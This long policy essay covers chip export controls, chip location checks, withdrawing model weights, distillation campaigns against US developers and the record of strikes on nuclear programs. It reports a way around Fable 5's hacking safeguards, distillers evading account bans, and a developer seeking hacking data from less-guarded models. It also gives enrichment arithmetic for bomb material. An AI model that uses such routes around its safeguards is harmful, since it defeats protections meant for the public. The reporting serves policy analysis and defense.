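Chinese companies keep smuggling Nvidia chips because they are better value than Huawei's. If Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much raw computing power as a dollar spent on the Ascend. A buyer who pays a smuggler double the usual price still gets 1.7 times as much, and can use Nvidia's better software. Huawei's chip compares well on memory speed, which matters more for running models than for training them. A ban on Nvidia chips therefore burdens companies training new models more than those serving existing ones.

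### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been shrinking, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world total, so the true share was probably nearer 8%. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent.

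Chinese developers describe a shortage. Egan reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge." These statements are more believable than most evidence on the subject, because a company gains little by telling its investors that it is short of an essential input, but they might still be partly meant to persuade Washington to relax the rules.

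The performance of Chinese models is harder to reconcile with a severe chip shortage. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out a little more than four months earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and in May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". By then, US officials and journalists had reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, which reduces the compute they need.

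Simple arithmetic suggests that we should expect a lead of months. At the growth rates given earlier, more chips and better methods together raise effective compute about ninefold a year. A developer with a fifth of its rival's chips, the same methods and the same growth would reach any given level of effective compute about nine months after its rival. With a tenth of the chips, the gap would be about a year. If China had to rely on Chinese-made memory, limiting it to chips equal to roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, the gap would be about two years.

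This is close to what supporters of the controls promise. Anthropic argues that closing the smuggling and rental routes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy, but independent figures support its account of the chip gap. On this view, the controls raise the cost of every chip and delay every Chinese model by some months, and the delay could grow because a developer with more compute can also run more experiments to find better methods.

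Critics think export controls will delay China only temporarily but do permanent damage, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips when they could, and a ban gives Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument when he lobbied for the H200 sales. Beijing's refusal to admit most of those chips supports the argument to some extent, since the Chinese government is willing to go without computing power now to build up its own industry.

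But China wanted to make its own chips before the controls existed. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its main chip fund years earlier. If Beijing restricts foreign chips anyway, ending the American controls would not take away Huawei's customers. Huawei is also falling further behind Nvidia, even though it is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still projected that its computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

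The strength of the critics' argument depends mainly on how long the controls need to last. If the decisive years for AI are 2027 and 2028, Chinese advanced lithography machines that arrive only in the 2030s would come too late to matter. But during a moratorium of several decades, China could bring every stage of production home, and the controls would lose the chokepoints they depend on. The MIRI draft avoids this problem only by having China join the agreement and accept limits on its factories.

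### Russia's smaller problem

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has faced a broader ban than China. It has no company like Huawei, but it also needs far fewer chips. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's best AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, the shipments contained nearly 8,900 chips, more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers.

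That shipment casts doubt on the claim that Yandex would need years to replace its chips if smoke from the October fires had ruined them. A single intermediary apparently moved more chips than that in five months. The route may be harder to use now that reporters have exposed it, but a trader can send a few hundred servers from many countries.

Sanctions have worked better against Russia's larger AI plans than its smaller ones. A few thousand chips can keep a search engine's language models up to date, but no pharmaceutical wholesaler could order enough to fill a data center like Colossus 2 without being questioned. The November rental rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russian developers can still try to buy chips from China, but Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand in their own country.

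### Chips that report where they are

In the Super Micro case, inspectors allegedly looked at stickers on empty boxes. Congress may soon mandate better checks through the Chip Security Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so that the department can catch diversion to China.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable ways to verify a chip's location, including audits at the customer's site and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. The most novel method measures how quickly a chip responds. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, so a dummy server with a sticker on it would fail the test. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers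 a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, and therefore isn't in China. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because delaying the answer only makes it seem farther away.

The check lets the enforcer learn that a chip has gone missing, perhaps within hours instead of the months it took in the Super Micro case. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip from the internet and keep using it, unless it also had a mechanism to shut itself down. But the enforcer would have a chance to stop the next shipment to the same customer, which would have been valuable against a scheme that ran for more than a year.

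Many chips would escape the check:

- Chips already in China, including the several hundred thousand that smugglers delivered before the law.
- Chips already installed elsewhere. A House Rules Committee (2025) text required the check only before a chip is exported or changes hands, within a year of the law's passage.
- Chips that Chinese companies rent. These are exactly where they should be.
- Chips made by Huawei.

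The gap for older chips would shrink quickly if the world's stock keeps tripling each year, since chips sold before the rule began would be about a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. This growth makes a list of targets out of date, but it helps an enforcer who can put a condition on every new sale. Such conditions only work while the enforcer controls the sales, so they help against smugglers in Malaysia but not against a Chinese chip factory.

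Some security specialists object to chip tracking itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the location feature to get into the systems that run on these chips. Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking was untested and might be impossible. The claim of impossibility has been hard to maintain since November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

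A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but neither chamber had voted on the final text. A June version, Huizenga (2026), starts with a government study of possible tracking methods, so the tracking requirement may take a while to arrive.

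Two other measures would go into the same bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China chip-making equipment. If the allies did not agree, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened part of the Match Act so that firms such as ASML could, with American permission, still service machines they have already sold. Those machines make the processors for Huawei's chips, so each permission would help Huawei keep up production.

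## Can model weights be withdrawn once copies exist?

An export ban can slow the arrival of new chips, but it does not affect finished models that people already have. To withdraw a model, an enforcer has to delete every copy or stop the remaining holders from running it.

### Keeping a copy and running one

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot launched in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At about half a byte per weight, the file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, which costs a few hundred dollars at most. Downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours.

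Running Kimi K3 takes far more equipment than storing it. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with 64 or more chips. At roughly $40,000 each, eight chips would cost $320,000, around a thousand times as much as the drive. Most people who download the model therefore can't run it themselves and have to use it through a company that hosts it.

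Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. In September, the best open-weight model of any size scored 3 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used. The best one that fits on one server was 10 points below, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below.

### The odds of destroying every copy

Suppose there are n copies of a file, and each survives an enforcement campaign with probability p, independently of the others. The enforcer destroys all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10 copies and p = 0.2, that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The enforcer destroys eight copies on average but usually leaves at least one. To have an even chance of destroying all ten, it would need to destroy each copy with probability 93%. For 1,000 copies, it would need 99.93%.

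One surviving copy of a file is as useful as ten, whereas a country that loses 80% of its chips loses 80% of its computing power. The surviving copy can also be duplicated, so the odds of eventually destroying every copy depend on how many are made between campaigns. If the number returns to ten after every failed campaign, the enforcer has an 11% chance of success each time and about even odds of succeeding within six campaigns. If the number instead doubles after every failure, the total chance of success is only about 12%, however long the enforcer keeps trying.

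Real copies are not fully independent, because one court order may cover all of a company's backups and a fire can destroy two drives in the same building. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten holders obey an order to delete the file, and that otherwise each copy survives with probability 0.4. Each copy's overall chance of survival is still 0.2, but the chance that all ten are destroyed is about 50%, compared with 11% if they were independent. An owner who wants the weights to survive should therefore keep copies in different buildings, companies and countries. Amazon customers who had stored their data only in Bahrain learned this after the drone strikes.

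### Withdrawing a model from one company

Model weights are easiest to withdraw when a single law-abiding company has all the copies. In June 2026 this was true of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic made Fable available to the public and limited access to Mythos to selected users.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was switching off both models for everyone. It could not block only foreigners on such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later, the department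 let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. By July 1, both models were back for all their usual users, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The order worked within hours because customers never had the weights. They sent requests over the internet to machines Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could stop answering them. Nobody had to find or delete a file, which also made the order easy to reverse.

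The order's legal basis was less certain. Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented because it treated access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power it used in the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic still obeyed immediately, although it disagreed with the order and had reportedly refused an earlier request to take Fable off the market.

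Switching off two models did not necessarily remove the ability that had worried the government. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but if it was right, a hacker could have used a competitor's model to find the same flaws. Anthropic later trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

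### After a leak or a release

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave the files, roughly 240 gigabytes in total, only to researchers who applied for them, under a license that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

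Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the software site GitHub over a popular tool for downloading the files. But people kept sharing the files, and within days a programmer had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had spread much further before anyone removed it. The company Runway published its weights in October 2022, in a file of about four gigabytes. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that the data used to train such models included images of child sexual abuse. They urged websites to stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, in August 2024 without explaining why. Other users soon uploaded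 the same file to the site again. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers changed the link.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models made to produce pictures of real people. Users saved copies before the site removed them. By July, reporters at 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

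Meta and Civitai were fairly weak enforcers. They could send notices and delete pages, but they couldn't search homes or imprison anyone, and no government had banned possession of the LLaMA files. A criminal penalty would presumably persuade more people to delete their copies. Failed removals are also easier to notice than successful ones, because nobody writes about an obscure model that disappeared from its only host. But LLaMA and Stable Diffusion had thousands of users in many countries, and the calculation above suggests that even a very effective police campaign would probably miss a copy.

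### Learning from a model's answers

An actor who can't get the file can try to reproduce the model by distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The result, Alpaca, was a usable chatbot and cost less than $600.

American developers now report campaigns thousands of times larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted about 190 million more from five Chinese developers, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of these between May and July, and Moonshot for 23 million. DeepSeek collected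 12.1 million in two weeks, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) 3.4 million in 17 days, and Xiaomi 400,000 in 20 days. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations the same month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also dispute the estimate that DeepSeek trained a leading model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

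Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to emphasize distillation, but Chinese documents confirm that it is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and other records found that distillation has moved from research into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

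Anthropic has argued that distilling a model well takes a minimum amount of computing power, so tighter chip controls would also hamper distillation. For a small model, that minimum is low. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Training an existing model with 30 billion weights on all the exchanges once would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in less than six weeks. That amount of computation is below the MIRI draft's cap on further training of existing models. Distilling into a model of Kimi K3's size, or using longer exchanges, would take much more computation.

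It is unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3's abilities. Its makers allegedly used answers from Fable 5, which Mozilla describes as "asserted, and unshown." In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation clearly helped but is far from a full explanation. Kimi K3 was larger than any earlier open-weight model, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's combined index of abilities was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distillation from Fable had been decisive, a score above the trend would have been more likely.

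### Blocking the distillers

Developers can try to stop distillation by closing accounts, another form of repeated enforcement. At first the distillers replaced the accounts easily. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its requests to a second group of accounts.

Banning accounts quickly greatly limits how much data each one can collect. At its peak, Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. If Anthropic had closed every account after two hours, each would have yielded about 70 exchanges at that rate, and collecting 151 million would have taken about two million accounts. Anthropic now often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic says early evidence suggests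 that its new safeguards have reduced how much data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

The distillers then reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose defenses they considered weaker. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. OpenAI had already found a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. When Zhipu wanted training data on hacking, it similarly gave up on Fable because of the safeguards and chose an older Anthropic model and another American company's best model instead.

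One developer's defenses are therefore not enough if its competitors leave their own models unprotected. The US agencies suggest that companies share information about distillers and quietly alter the answers they give to suspected ones. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

### How soon others catch up

Even perfect protection against theft and distillation would leave other developers free to train an equivalent model. If they publish the weights, anyone can download a substitute for the withdrawn model. Several analyses measure how long such substitutes take to appear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects comparisons for different abilities and types of hardware. The British government's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones, according to NDTV's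 *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model's release date with that of the earliest public closed model that scored at least as high, and his results appear in a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Models compared with the closed leaders | Measured by | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, all abilities | Epoch AI | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
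| Leading Chinese open-weight models | AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Open-weight models, by length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Best open-weight model for hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 | December 2026 |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | Epoch AI | A year or less | August 2025 |

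The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show why estimates differ. An open model is closest to the leading models on the day it comes out, and the lag then grows until a better open model replaces it. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is less impressive in practical use and estimates that it is at least four months behind overall, most likely six. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* averages over dozens of tests and puts China's best models about six and a half months behind.

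Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute's estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's rose slightly, from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. The lag could grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, as Anthropic says they seem to be doing.

Permanently banning Fable 5 would probably not have kept its abilities from the public for long. By September 1, people could download Kimi K3, which scored two points below Fable 5 on the index Mozilla used. A permanent ban might have delayed Kimi K3 somewhat if Moonshot did train it partly on Fable's answers. Pressure on China alone would not stop such releases either, because American companies also publish weights. Raschka's comparison puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the closed models at release, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind.

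### Guarding the file

Developers can also protect weights before anyone steals them. Hendrycks and colleagues think known flaws in a developer's computers are fairly straightforward to fix, but insiders are much harder to stop, including employees who leak weights because they believe everyone should have them. Strict security slows down the researchers who work with the weights every day.

Large weight files take a long time to steal over a network. If a developer limits outgoing data from its secure machines to a total of 10 megabits per second, copying 1.56 terabytes takes more than 14 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. A thief can shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely, or carry it out on a drive, so the limit works only alongside physical security.

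Keeping weights secure for several years is harder than keeping them secure for one. If five developers each have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a theft, the chance that all five last five years is only 28%. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and estimates that developers would need years of work, and probably government help, to withstand the most capable state hackers.

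The weights only need to stay secret until open models catch up, though. If that takes four to seven months, a thief gains about that much time over someone who waits. Theft is much more damaging if a developer's secret models are years ahead of those the public can download, or if governments have agreed to stop publishing weights. Under a moratorium, old weights could remain the most capable available for a decade, and guards would have to protect them all that time.

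### Removing copies from large hosts

Enforcers can still make a model harder to use after its weights are public. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, and cloud companies can stop running the model for customers. For a model like Kimi K3, stopping the cloud services is probably more effective. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August were open-weight. Their users don't need their own copies or chips. If the hosts obeyed an order to drop one of these models, most of its users would lose access immediately, even though copies of the weights would remain on thousands of drives.

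But a company in another country could ignore the order and keep running the model. Small image models are even harder to suppress, because their users run them at home.

### When limiting chips makes up for a lost file

Limits on chips work best against a small group that wants to run a very large model. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters, have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory. The Kimi K3 file is larger than that, so the chips' owner would have to keep part of the model in slower memory and wait much longer for each answer.

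A state usually already has enough chips to run a published model. Mozilla's figure is 64 chips per copy of Kimi K3, so the roughly 3,600 chips in Yandex's supercomputers could run more than fifty copies. Even if export controls prevent Russia from training a leading model, it can still run one that somebody else has published.

Limits on chips also constrain heavy use of a model more than light use. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Limits on chips won't stop a criminal who needs one such attack. An actor who wants AI to do the work of a large research laboratory needs far more computing power. If one eight-chip machine could serve 50 AI researchers at a time, 10,000 AI researchers would need 1,600 chips, costing about $64 million.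 Enforcers have a reasonable chance of noticing an order that large.

Models that run on small machines also keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. If the lag is still that short, owners of ordinary gaming computers will have something like Fable 5's abilities by the middle of 2027. It could take longer, since Epoch has not updated the figure and the best open models have grown too large for such machines. Until then, limiting large clusters can keep those abilities from most individuals who have the weights, but afterwards the enforcer would have to restrict gaming computers as well.

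## What do repeated attacks on nuclear programs show?

No government has yet spent years attacking another country's AI program, so people who propose this mostly reason from nuclear history. Yudkowsky cited Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, and Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The best-known cases are the attacks on Germany's heavy water supply in Norway and on the nuclear programs of Iraq, Syria and Iran.

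A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a chemical plant then separates it. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion. An enrichment plant has to raise that share to around 90%, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Both routes need large plants, which an attacker can bomb.

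### Heavy water in Norway, 1942 to 1944

German physicists planned a reactor that used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. The physicists' only source of heavy water was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. The Allies attacked the plant or its output four times in fifteen months.

- November 1942. Two gliders carrying British commandos crashed on the way to the plant, and the Germans executed the survivors.
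- February 1943. Norwegian saboteurs, whom the British had trained, got into the basement and blew up the heavy-water equipment, along with about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans had the plant running again by April.
- November 1943. American aircraft dropped about 700 bombs, most of which missed. This set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a history of such attacks.
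- February 1944. The Germans gave up on Vemork and tried to take the remaining heavy water and some of the equipment to Germany. Saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it across a Norwegian lake.

The attacks were too far apart to keep the plant shut, and it ran for about seven months between the repair and the bombing. Supply ended because the Germans tired of the attacks and decided to move, which put the barrels on a ferry, where they were much easier to destroy than in a guarded basement.

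The losses probably kept Germany from getting a working reactor. Its last attempt, in early 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and would have needed roughly half as much again to sustain a chain reaction. But the attacks probably did not prevent a German bomb. By mid-1942, before the first raid, German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and had cut the work back to a modest research project.

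### Iraq, 1980 to 2003

France supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for civilian research. Iranian jets attacked it in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and did little damage. Israeli jets destroyed it in June 1981.

It isn't clear how much danger the raid removed. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting it. If Iraq had diverted material, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq's intentions were clear enough and the inspections were weak.

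The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The program was very inefficient, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein had committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and work on the weapon itself had begun by 1987.

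Iraq's nuclear program came under attack again in 1991, when the United States bombed its sites during the Gulf War. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, but inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Many of the bombs also missed, according to Fuhrmann.

UN inspectors then eliminated what the bombing could not, demolishing buildings and equipment and removing the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium by early 1994. Sanctions limited what Iraq could import. In January 1993 the United States also fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, which the Gulf War had left largely intact. Fuhrmann thinks this strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days but apparently hit only one site relevant to the nuclear program. Inspectors were then out of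 the country for almost four years.

After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam had hoped to revive the program once sanctions ended, but the skills and equipment it required had decayed.

Iraq was the target of two different campaigns. In 1981 Israel destroyed the most important building and left, and Iraq was free to try something else. After 1991 Iraq had foreign inspectors in its factories, limited access to its own oil money, and good reason to expect more bombing. The second campaign worked much better, but it followed a crushing military defeat. It is hard to tell how much the inspections and sanctions would have achieved without that defeat. The campaign was also expensive to keep up, and by the late 1990s several governments wanted to end the sanctions.

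### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. It had not started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and nobody has found a replacement.

This is the clearest success of the strikes, but Syria was also the easiest target. Its program depended on one building and one foreign supplier. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to retaliate or rebuild. Syria's restraint was also tested only briefly. Once civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later seized the area, Syria could hardly have rebuilt the reactor even if Assad had wanted to.

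### Sabotage in Iran before 2025

Stuxnet broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran, which makes its own centrifuges, replaced the broken ones within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

Later attacks did more damage, but Iran also reacted more strongly. An explosion hit Natanz in July 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons research, in November 2020, and another explosion hit Natanz in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel. Days after the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law that curtailed inspections from February 2021. Days after the April 2021 explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time.

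Diplomacy between these rounds of sabotage achieved more than the sabotage did. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, dismantled most of its centrifuges and kept enrichment within a 3.67% limit. The American government estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The agreement began to break down in 2018, when the United States withdrew.

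### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iranian officials have since said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

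The lost production was substantial. In the spring of 2025, Iran was adding about 40 kilograms a month to its stock of 60% enriched uranium. If its plants had kept up that rate until November 2026, it would have had about 680 kilograms more, enough for around sixteen more bombs after further enrichment.

But the strikes probably missed the uranium Iran already had. When the bombing started, the stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The Arms Control Association thinks this uranium likely survived. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels under a mountain at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance.

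The stockpile matters so much because nearly all the work of making bomb material goes into the early stages of enrichment. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 60% enriched uranium takes about 2 units if the leftover uranium is at 20%. Around 99% of the work has therefore already been done on the stockpile.

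The IAEA estimates that a bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that from Iran's stockpile would take roughly 62 units of enrichment work. Iran had thousands of centrifuges before June 2025, and a linked group of 170 of its IR-6 models can do about 900 units a year, so it could finish in less than four weeks. A small hidden workshop would therefore be enough, as long as Iran can get at the stockpile.

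Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a bomb, and afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from May. A very large bombing campaign by two of the world's strongest air forces therefore added about six months. The estimate counts from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so it would stay the same for years if Iran neither made that decision nor repaired anything.

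The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. The strikes damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab already hit in 2025. Israel also bombed a uranium-processing facility and Minzadehei, an underground site near Tehran where Israel said Iran had moved much of its nuclear work after the first war. After two months of fighting, the intelligence estimate had not changed.

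The Straits Times gives two reasons. American forces concentrated on conventional weapons and Iran's leaders, and few large nuclear targets remained that they could destroy easily and safely. Both reasons suggest that repeated strikes bring diminishing returns. The first round destroyed the big, visible plants, leaving a few hundred kilograms of material in tunnels, some equipment and the people who know how to use it.

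Some expect a longer delay. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for more than forty years, is unsure the damage will achieve more than "another two or three years", according to Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*. The American estimate is for a rush to a first bomb using the surviving stockpile. Rebuilding Iran's enrichment industry would more plausibly take years.

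### What Iran has rebuilt

IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They have not returned to any of the bombed facilities. Murphy reports that they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The agency cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is, how many centrifuges the country has, or whether it is enriching uranium anywhere.

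The IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the bombing started before they could. Iran has said that the plant was attacked too, but nobody outside the country can verify this.

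Iran says inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings to justify attacks. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports, but inspections have not resumed.

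Satellites provide most of the remaining evidence. In July, CNN found repair work at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Analysts think Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, lies more than 300 feet underground, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites despite diplomacy* (2026).

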